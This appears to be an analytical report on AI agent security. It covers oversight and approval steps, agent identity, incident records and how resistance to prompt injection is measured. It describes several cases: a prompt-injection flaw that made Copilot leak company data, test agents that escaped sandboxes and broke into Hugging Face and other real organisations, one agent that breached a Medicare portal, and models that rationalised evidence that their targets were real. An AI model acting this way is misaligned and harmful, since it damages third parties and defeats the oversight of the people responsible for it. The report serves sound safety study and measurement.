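Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines a turn in Claude Code as the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat.

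Users gave Claude Code more autonomy as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

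That is plausible for software, where people can test the results and undo many mistakes, but it is less reassuring for security. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). They also commonly interrupted because they had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but most interruptions appear to have been about getting the work done. Someone watching an agent send an email may also not have time to stop it.

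Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. Asking can prevent misunderstandings when the agent detects that it is uncertain, but it protects less against prompt injection, because a misled agent may not detect any uncertainty.

### Keeping approval for irreversible actions

The Frontier Model Forum sees value in asking people to confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions, but worries that some approval steps create an "illusion of oversight" because users ignore them or click through. It also considers checking every output impractical when many agents work in parallel. Anthropic's tester study, published two months after the Forum's brief, suggests that the worry about approval steps is justified, at least for coding agents that ask often.

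Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It thinks the focus should be on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems a business depends on.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions could greatly reduce the number of requests. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions were irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 1,000 actions would ask for approval about eight times. People would probably give each request more attention if there were eight instead of 1,000, although Anthropic's study didn't test this.

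The 0.8% figure won't apply to every agent, since nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. An email assistant might spend all day sending emails to customers, which is Anthropic's example of an irreversible action. The figure also relies on Claude's classifications of the actions. Some reversible actions need care too. A user can stop sharing a document, but strangers who have already read it will still know what it said.

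An agent may also misjudge whether it can undo an action. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that mistakes a system other people are using for a test system. The harness could always require approval for certain tools or recipients, so that those cases don't depend on the model's judgment. This would produce some unnecessary requests, but far fewer than requiring approval for every action.

### Telling the agent from its user

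When an agent uses its user's session, the service's records may show only that the user acted. An investigator might then be unable to tell whether the user or the agent sent the resignation letter. South calls this use of the session impersonation and recommends explicit delegation instead, in which the agent presents a credential that identifies it separately from the user and shows what the user has allowed it to do. The service could then record that the agent acted on the user's behalf and refuse anything outside the agent's permissions. It could also cut off the agent without locking the user out.

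The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) similarly calls for companies to extend their existing identity systems to give agents distinct identities. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction with its cloud browser, which adds a cryptographic signature to its requests so that websites can verify that they came from ChatGPT (*ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*). A site could use the signature to apply stricter rules to agents, but it can't tell from the signature whether the user wanted the request.

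Many of the details are unsettled. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need. They also ask how to decide whether a user may see information that an agent has combined from several sources, and how to link each action to a person's approval in a way that nobody can later deny. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper received over 600 formal responses.

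This is harder when an agent works with other agents or serves a team. An agent that helps an assistant should receive only the permissions it needs for its part of the task, but South finds no clear mechanism for narrowing permissions at each handover. There is also no widely used protocol for an agent that serves a team. Such an agent might read a salary file with a manager's permission and then use what it learned to answer a junior colleague.

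Even with separate identities, the records in the resignation case could show that the assistant sent the letter and had permission to send email, but not whether the idea came from the user or a stranger's message. Booth and colleagues propose tracking where an agent's prompts and other inputs come from, partly to help decide what it should be allowed to do. A harness can record everything the model read before it acted, but working out which passage caused the action is harder because the model processes all the passages together.

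## What has gone wrong with agents in use?

Most of the well-documented damage has come from agents that overstepped with no attacker present, usually while a developer was testing or training them. Researchers have also shown that attackers could use planted instructions to steal data through a widely used office assistant, but there is no evidence that criminals did so. Several problems went unnoticed for weeks or months, so there are probably others that nobody has found.

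### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's data, which can include emails, stored files, Teams chats and internal documents, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. A flaw called EchoLeak let a specially crafted email expose that data without anyone clicking on anything.

*EchoLeak* (2025) describes a flaw in Copilot that an attacker could exploit without an account at the target company or any way to question Copilot directly. The attacker could plant instructions in an email to an employee, who only had to use Copilot now and then. Once Copilot processed the email, the instructions could make it retrieve internal data and leak it.

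EchoLeak got past several safeguards that Microsoft already had in place. A classifier looked for prompt injection, a filter removed some external links from Copilot's answers, and browser settings limited which websites its interface could load content from. The attack made Copilot a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into misusing its own access on an attacker's behalf.

Aim Labs, a security research group, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by 11 June, according to Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (2025). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. The fix required no action from customers, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported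 no evidence of malicious use.

The score measures how bad an attack could be, not how many took place. The lack of evidence is only somewhat reassuring, because victims have little reason to report an attack that doesn't require them to do anything unusual.

### Attacks in the wild

Security researchers found EchoLeak by looking for flaws, PromptArmor demonstrated its attack on Google's coding tool as research, and OpenAI's browser agent sent the resignation letter during OpenAI's own testing, so none of the three cases involved a criminal.

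Criminals are interested, though. They are developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents, as Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. That is evidence of intent, not of how often attacks happen or succeed. Frequency is hard to establish, partly because people can count an "attempt" in very different ways:

- Someone who scans the web can count pages that contain hidden instructions. The total will include pages that no agent ever visits, as well as pranks and researchers' tests.
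- A developer can count how often its detector flags something an agent has read. This is closer to the number of exposures, but it includes false alarms and misses any attack the detector doesn't recognise.
- An investigator can count agents that carried out a planted instruction. This is closest to actual harm, but somebody has to notice the harm first.

If a scan found twice as many planted pages as the year before, users would not necessarily face twice the risk. One page on a popular site could cause more exposures than a thousand obscure pages. The 272,000 attempts in the public competition don't measure that risk either, because the organisers invited people to attack.

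### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents taking part in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face's production systems without anyone telling them to.

OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be highly persistent could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the public internet, but they got out through an internal service that supplied software packages.

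OpenAI reconstructs what happened in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026):

1. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in the package service. By 26 May, some had exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team observed agents using the notes and going online when they weren't allowed to.
2. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents that were using the package service to communicate and to move through the network. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
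3. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had knocked out the service, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July.
4. From 8 July, agents found new flaws and got online again. They collected Hugging Face users' login credentials that were publicly exposed on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they used them to break into the company's production systems.

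The agents were looking for material to help them complete their test, and they inferred that Hugging Face might hold it. This is specification gaming on a large scale. They ran code on 41 production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access in several parts of the system.

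Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion carried out from start to finish by an autonomous agent system. The company had found no tampering with its public models or datasets. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. It did not connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July, after an alert about other activity led investigators to a store of Hugging Face credentials. By then, nine days had passed since the first agent ran code on Hugging Face's systems, and about eight weeks since OpenAI staff had first seen agents getting online.

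People saw warning signs three times before the break-in but underestimated them, and OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response. It also says that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. That may be right, but the test ran without those safeguards, and Hugging Face had no say in this.

### Anthropic's four intrusions

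OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. Four of the six hit the same company, so Anthropic grouped the runs into three incidents.

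All the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. As in OpenAI's test, the usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off.

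Anthropic added a fourth incident in September. The table combines the two accounts.

| Model | What the agent did | What happened when it met signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, took credentials and user data, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems, then used stolen credentials to get into a security company | Kept describing the internet as simulated |
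| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

The earliest of the first three incidents discovered took place in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified all three by the next day, and notified the organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. The fourth incident dated from January, and Anthropic's first search had missed it. Staff found it in August only because they were gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe.

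Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had repeatedly described its targets as simulated. By September it thought that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards concluding the targets were simulated, and that Anthropic had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

Anthropic based this partly on experiments in which it restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also reran the research model that had stopped on its own. That model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped in the original incident by luck.

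Both explanations seem right to me as far as they go, but they call for different remedies.

 

Closing the internet connection would have prevented all four incidents, whatever the model's reasoning. But an agent that explains away evidence of harm could do so in other settings, including ones where it needs internet access to do its job.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience with Mythos 5 after deliberately leaving internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The cyber safeguards were also off in this test.

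### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into an Australian government website. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Then it found a way to make the server of a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, carry out the agent's instructions.

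Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline, using emails and texts that the government later released:

- **19 June:** The agent breached the portal.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, after a retrospective review covering billions of test and training runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
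- **11 September:** The agency's staff saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** The agency confirmed that the vulnerability existed.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to email the agency about it. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard nine days after that email, about three months after the breach. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, but OpenAI already knew about the breach during the second.

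The direct harm appears to have been small. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026), but he criticised OpenAI's response (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

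The agency had no way of knowing that it needed to fix the flaw until OpenAI's email arrived, and anyone else who found the flaw before then could have used it too.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Some of the cases Anthropic disclosed on 9 October were closer to everyday web use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) groups them into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

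Claude Haiku 4.5 used a local police department's tip line form to report that it might have information about a homicide and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic says it has briefed the White House on the government cases and notified each agency involved.

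Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the intrusions and says they had minimal real-world impact. But they show a limit of keeping an agent logged out of its user's accounts. Public forms usually accept submissions from anyone, so the agent can still waste an investigator's time or mislead a stranger.

### What incident records leave out

How many incidents are found depends heavily on who is looking. Anthropic found its first three intrusions after another company's disclosure prompted it to search, and the fourth while preparing files for an outside evaluator. A developer that keeps few transcripts, or never searches them, will have few incidents to report. A long list of published incidents may therefore mean that a company's agents misbehave often, or that the company looks hard and is open about what it finds.

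Developers also largely decide whether to publish incidents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like these. In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed six incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026). By 16 October it had published 19 cases (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI rated two of the latest ones "critical", yet it had taken months to discover or disclose them.

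Meanwhile, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of possible incidents, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*. Many of these may be harmless or false alarms, so the gap between tens of thousands and 19 doesn't prove that companies are hiding serious cases. But outsiders can't check how the companies decide which incidents are serious. US Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year one of its internally deployed models had acted outside its authorised container. In a follow-up letter, his office complained that Anthropic's reply did not address the question (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

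Public databases collect what companies and journalists publish, but the number of entries is not a reliable count of incidents. The OECD's incident monitor has at least two entries for the Hugging Face breach, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) and *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026). The AI Incident Database treats the breach as one incident but has separate entries for intrusions that Anthropic announced together.

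Early entries can also go out of date. An AI-generated summary in the OECD monitor says the breach involved no theft of customer data, but OpenAI's later report describes agents downloading a private file from a user's account and rows from private datasets.

### The missing denominator

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of times one could have happened, but developers seldom publish how many sessions their agents run, let alone how many of those sessions gave the agent enough access to do damage. The few available figures come from tests, and they vary widely.

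| What investigators examined | What they found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 43 AISI test runs of Mythos 5, with internet access | 9 runs with unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations | About 1 in 5 |
| 141,006 Anthropic test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access | 6 runs with break-ins | About 1 in 23,500 |
| About 481 million Anthropic transcripts of many kinds | 7 runs with break-ins | About 1 in 69 million |

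The highest rate is more than ten million times the lowest. This is partly because AISI counted a wider range of actions, while Anthropic's figures cover only its most serious cases. The bigger reason is that many of the 481 million transcripts came from work unrelated to breaking into computers, where an agent had little opportunity to do so. Including them lowers the rate without making any cyber test safer. The AISI figure has the clearest denominator, but it comes from only 43 runs, so the true rate for that test could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. None of the three figures applies to a customer asking an agent to sort an inbox.

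Trends in published totals are just as hard to interpret, because the totals also depend on how many sessions agents run and how many of those the developer searches for incidents. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer reports 10 incidents one year and 20 the next. If its agents ran four times as many sessions in the second year, the rate of reported incidents halved. If the developer also searched only a tenth of its sessions in the first year and all of them in the second, the true rate probably fell to about a twentieth, even though the published total doubled.

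## How is an agent's resistance to attack measured?

Incident records rarely include the number of attacks attempted, but testers know this number because they decide how many attacks to run. They usually report an attack success rate, which can vary enormously depending on how they calculate it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports a desktop test in which an automated attacker succeeded twice. Those two successes amounted to 0.07% of its attempts, but 14% of the scenarios had at least one success.

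### How a test is built

A scenario is one test set-up. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, each scenario had four parts. For an email assistant, they might be:

1. the user's task, such as summarising the morning's email
2. the place where the attacker can plant text, such as the body of one message
3. the attacker's goal, such as forwarding a contract to an outside address
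4. a rule for deciding whether the attack worked

The tester plants an attack, runs the agent and applies the rule. In the competition, the attacker's goal was always closely related to the agent's task. For instance, the attacker might try to make a coding agent add a hidden way into the software while fixing a bug. Such a goal is probably harder for the model to resist than an unrelated one, because the harmful action looks more like part of the job.

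Tests on real software must also specify the application's starting state and what the attacker may see and do. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) specifies both for 46 scenarios built around 10 agent applications that other developers had written, including an email tool, an online shop and a banking assistant. The starting state matters because an attack can change stored data. If the first attack leaves a false note in an assistant's memory, the second run begins with an already compromised agent, and its result is weak evidence about the second attack.

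Many tests also make sure the agent reads the planted text. Anthropic chose the environments for its browser test so that the model would always encounter the attack, which makes the result a rate per exposure.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

An agent's report of what it did is poor evidence. It may say it has forwarded a file when it hasn't, or forward the file without mentioning it. Zhou and colleagues therefore check the application's records. In one scenario, a shopping agent must not give a customer's account and order details to an outside seller. The attack counts as a success only if those details appear in an email the agent sent.

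They also separate a failed attack from a failed test. If the planted text never reaches the agent, or the run times out, the agent hasn't resisted anything. The distinction matters to companies that buy automated red-teaming services, which generate attacks and try them on a customer's agent. Zhou and colleagues tested four of these services and found verified success rates from 21.0% to 25.4%. Together, the services succeeded in only 18 of the 46 scenarios. The agents in the other 28 may be well defended, or the services may have been too weak to find the flaws, and a company with a clean report from one service can't tell which is true.

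The competition used two checks. A program compared the agent's actions with the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply, mainly on whether it kept the attack hidden from the user. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass both.

The second check lowers the published rates considerably. About 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the harmful action, and about half of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives the published figure of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only about a quarter passed the second check, so its published 0.5% implies a harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. A hidden attack is worse for the user, who doesn't know to respond, but a contract sent to a stranger can't be taken back even if the assistant admits sending it in its summary. The rates before the second check are the better guide to how often a model obeys planted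 instructions.

In the contest for human attackers that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran for *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an attack counted only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's. For automated attacks, the agent had to complete only the attacker's task. A lower success rate for the humans would therefore not by itself show that they were worse attackers.

Chance also affects the result. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. The researchers had scored each attack only once per model during the competition, so some attacks recorded as failures would presumably have succeeded on another try.

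### Per attempt, per scenario and within k attempts

Testers use three main versions of the attack success rate:

- The rate per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts.
- The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.
- The rate within k attempts is the chance that an attacker with k tries at a scenario succeeds at least once, averaged over the scenarios.

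If there are N scenarios, attempts are independent, and each attempt in scenario i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the rate within k attempts is:

(1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

With k = 1, this is the average of the pᵢ. Both it and the rate per scenario rise with k, so a rate per scenario is uninformative unless the tester also gives the number of attempts.

In Anthropic's desktop test, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in all. These results are for models with extended thinking and without the safeguard that checks incoming content for planted instructions.

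| Model | Successful attempts, out of 2,800 | Scenarios with at least one success, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 (0.07%) | 2 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 (0.18%) | 1 (7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63 (2.25%) | 4 (29%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 (2.50%) | 6 (43%) |

Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in a smaller share of attempts than attacks on Opus 5, but in a larger share of scenarios. Neither ranking is reliable, because a couple of lucky attempts could reverse it, and Anthropic says it can't distinguish the per-attempt difference from noise. Engineers can still learn from where the attacks succeeded. All five successes against Opus 5 came in one scenario, so fixing one weakness might have stopped them all, while the two against Fable 5.1 came in separate scenarios.

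Successful attacks on Fable 5 were concentrated in certain scenarios, as they had been for Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's browser tests. If each attempt had an independent 2.5% chance of success, the attacker would probably have succeeded at least once in all 14 scenarios, but it succeeded in only six. Fable 5 was very resistant in some situations and fairly weak in others, so the overall 2.5% success rate doesn't accurately describe either.

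Which attack success rate to use depends on the attacker. The rate per attempt suits a stranger who sends one email and moves on. The rate within k attempts fits better when an attacker can keep trying against the same company, where k is the number of tries the attacker could make before someone noticed.

The rate per scenario is also imprecise, because there are usually few scenarios. People designed Anthropic's 14 scenarios as tests, so they are not a random sample of desktop tasks. Even if they were, two failures would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 2% to 43%.

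An agent's measured attack success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the competition could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and submit it for judging only if it seemed to have worked. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was therefore 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues use attempts, which is the better choice for estimating how hard a model is to attack, because the discarded tries also took effort.

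### Whether the agent still does its job

An agent that refuses to read email will never obey an instruction planted in one, but it also can't complete tasks that require reading email. Testers therefore also need to measure *utility*, the share of user tasks that the agent completes. They can measure it without an attack, to see how much resistance reduces it in ordinary use, and during an attack, to see whether the attack disrupts the user's task even when the attacker's goal fails.

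Suppose two agents each get 100 tasks, and each task contains one planted instruction. Agent A completes 90 tasks and obeys two planted instructions. Agent B completes 40 and obeys one. B has half the attack success rate, but it obeys 2.5 planted instructions for every 100 tasks it completes, compared with 2.2 for A. A company that needs a fixed amount of work done would be slightly safer with A.

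Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, find that weaker agents may have low measured risk because they have limited ability to carry out tasks, including the attacker's. They recommend judging candidate models on utility and risk together. In the human contest for *The Attacker Moves Second*, an attack counted only if the agent also finished the user's task, so an agent that often failed at users' tasks would have looked more secure.

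### From AgentDojo to public competitions

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, is one of the most widely used tests of this kind. It simulates everyday work such as banking, workplace chat and travel planning, and pairs ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals. Software checks automatically whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Researchers can also add their own attacks. Zhu and Yang did this, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues had the human competitors in their study do the same. AgentDojo covers agents with text-based tools but not coding agents or agents that operate a graphical screen.

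A *static benchmark* runs the same set of attacks against every model. Its results are easy to compare, but it covers only the attacks its designers thought of. To find more, researchers can invite the public to attack the models. In 2025, Zou and colleagues published the results of a large competition to attack AI agents that used text-based tools. Participants did not have to hide their attacks from the user.

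Dziemian and colleagues added that requirement and extended the competition to other kinds of agents. Gray Swan hosted the competition and designed 41 scenarios with AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. Eighteen were for agents with text-based tools, 15 for coding agents and eight for agents operating a screen. The published success rates exclude the four scenarios designed for an opening round. Participants competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks.

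Several rules affect how to read the results:

- Participants saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact action they had to cause.
- They could plant text in one place, and the agent had one turn to respond. An attacker who builds up an attack over several exchanges might do better.
- Gray Swan hid the models' names and shuffled them for each participant, so that people wouldn't all go after the most famous one.
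- Most models ran with extended thinking switched off, and Gray Swan asked developers to turn off separate filters. The results therefore describe the models, not the finished products.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack. That is reasonable given what the attackers knew, but a more skilled attacker could beat the average participant, so the rates aren't strictly an upper bound. OpenAI later ran an automated attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the competition's scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human attackers.

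Here too, the attack success rate was much higher when counted by scenario than by attempt. Participants succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, but broke it at least once in 13 of the 37 main scenarios, or 35%. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The measured rate also depends on which attacks are used. When the organisers tested every model on 2,679 of the successful attacks, Opus 4.5's rate rose from 0.5% to 2.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 8.5% to 45%. The rates rose because the second set left out the hundreds of thousands of attempts that had failed. The ranking changed too. Gemini had been the easiest model to attack in the competition, but Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier did worse in the reruns, at 53% and 51%.

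### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan uses attacks from its competitions in a static benchmark of indirect prompt injection. The version in Anthropic's September system card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked well across different models. The attacks try to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money.

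| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

In Anthropic's comparison, the best model from another developer was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

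These figures also show that weaknesses cluster in particular scenarios. If every attempt on Fable 5 had the same independent 0.6% chance of success, the rate within 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.994^15, or about 8.6%, but the measured rate is 6.5%. Rounding can't explain the gap, since even 0.55% per attempt would give about 7.9%.

Gray Swan ran about 7,100 tests on Fable 5.1, and five attacks succeeded. Agents operating a screen were the weakest, with an attack success rate of 4.1% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding agents and 0.0% for agents with text-based tools. Because attacks succeeded in two of these settings, the five successes must have come from between two and five of the 37 scenarios. The same test that produced the headline rate of 0.1% therefore gives a per-scenario rate of between 5% and 14%. The improvement on Fable 5 is too large to be luck, but with so few successes,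 a difference between 0.1% and 0.2% would mean little.

The comparison with other developers' models has some known biases. Models attacked in the competition tend to do worse on the benchmark because participants tailored some of the attacks to them, so Anthropic excluded those models. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, but Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other companies' models in their publicly available form, with whatever safeguards those include. If any of those models had extra protection, the comparison understates Claude's lead.

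However, the Claude models had their usual classifiers for dangerous requests. When a classifier blocks a request, a different model can answer it instead, which is called a *fallback*. In 23% of the tests labelled "Fable 5.1", the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered. This hardly affected the benchmark result, because attacks succeeded at almost the same rate on both models, 0.06% and 0.07%.

### Partly successful attacks

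All these rates count an attack as either a success or a failure, so an agent that starts to follow a planted instruction and then stops counts the same as one that ignores it.

Zhu and Yang's method, TrajRed, measures how far an agent gets toward an attacker's goal. For each goal, the tester lists a sequence of tool calls that would achieve it and checks how many of them the agent made. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to pay a bill that contains a planted instruction to send money elsewhere. If the attacker's sequence has four calls, one agent might make none of them, while another makes three but stops before the transfer. Both would have an attack success rate of zero, but most people would trust the first agent more.

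Such a measure is most useful when few attacks succeed, because it can still distinguish between models whose attack success rates are all close to zero. It also helps testers improve their attacks. When Zhu and Yang trained an attacker to push agents further along these routes, it succeeded in 77.1% of attempts on AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks, compared with 58.3% for the next best automated method in their comparison.

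Partial progress is harder to interpret than success, though. The first three steps might be harmless look-ups that the agent needed for the user's task anyway. An agent may also reach the attacker's goal by a route the tester didn't foresee, so Zhu and Yang still define success as achieving the goal by any route. An agent that stops just before the transfer may have recognised the attack or failed for an unrelated reason.

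### Why developers' figures do not line up

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "defender success rate", the share of queries on which the model withstood the attack. Against indirect attacks by GPT-Red, this rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of only about three. Both results show that Astra resists planted instructions better than Sol, but the two tests give very different estimates of how much better.

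| Published result | What the figure counts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 on desktops: 0.07% | Successful attempts | An automated attacker that Gray Swan optimised on the test scenarios |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 on the Gray Swan benchmark: 1.0% | Chance of success within 15 attempts | 1,804 stored attacks |
| OpenAI, Astra in internal tests: 0.21% | Successful attacks per query to the model | OpenAI's own automated attacker |
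| OpenAI, Astra on the Gray Swan benchmark: 8.5% | Chance of success within 15 attempts | 1,810 stored attacks |

The two Gray Swan results are the closest to a fair comparison, because the sets of attacks are nearly the same size and come from the same series of competitions. OpenAI says Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards enabled, which should have helped it. An eightfold gap is hard to explain by small differences in set-up, so Fable 5.1 probably resists these attacks better than Astra. It may not have the same lead against new ones, because Gray Swan gave participating developers the attacks that had worked on their own models after the competition, and a developer could have used these in training.

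The benchmark figures above for Google's Gemini models come from Gray Swan's tests, as reported in a competitor's system card. They vary so much between versions that a figure for "Gemini" without a version number is almost useless. In the reruns after the competition, attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

Smaller developers use the same outside testers. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists evaluations that use Gray Swan's stored attacks and its automated attacker, Shade. Comparing Shade's results between companies requires particular care because Gray Swan trains it against earlier Claude models for Anthropic's tests, so it may have learned weaknesses that only Claude models share.

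Results can differ widely even within one document. On coding tasks, stored attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts. When Gray Swan used a version of Shade that it had trained on the 40 scenarios in the test, 9.26% of single attempts succeeded, and at least one attack succeeded in 31 of the scenarios within 200 attempts. Most of that second result reflects Opus 4.8, which gave 95% of the valid responses because a classifier for dangerous cyber requests kept blocking Fable 5.1. None of the attacks succeeded in the 369 cases where Fable 5.1 answered directly. But zero isn't a fair estimate of Fable 5.1's own rate, because the classifier determined which requests it answered, and those may have contained attacks that were easier to resist.

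Test results can also be mislabeled. Gray Swan found that some of its earlier tests of Claude models "without thinking" had run with thinking turned on, because a default setting had changed. Anthropic's September card corrects the mistake, but readers need to know about the mistake when they compare that card with earlier ones.

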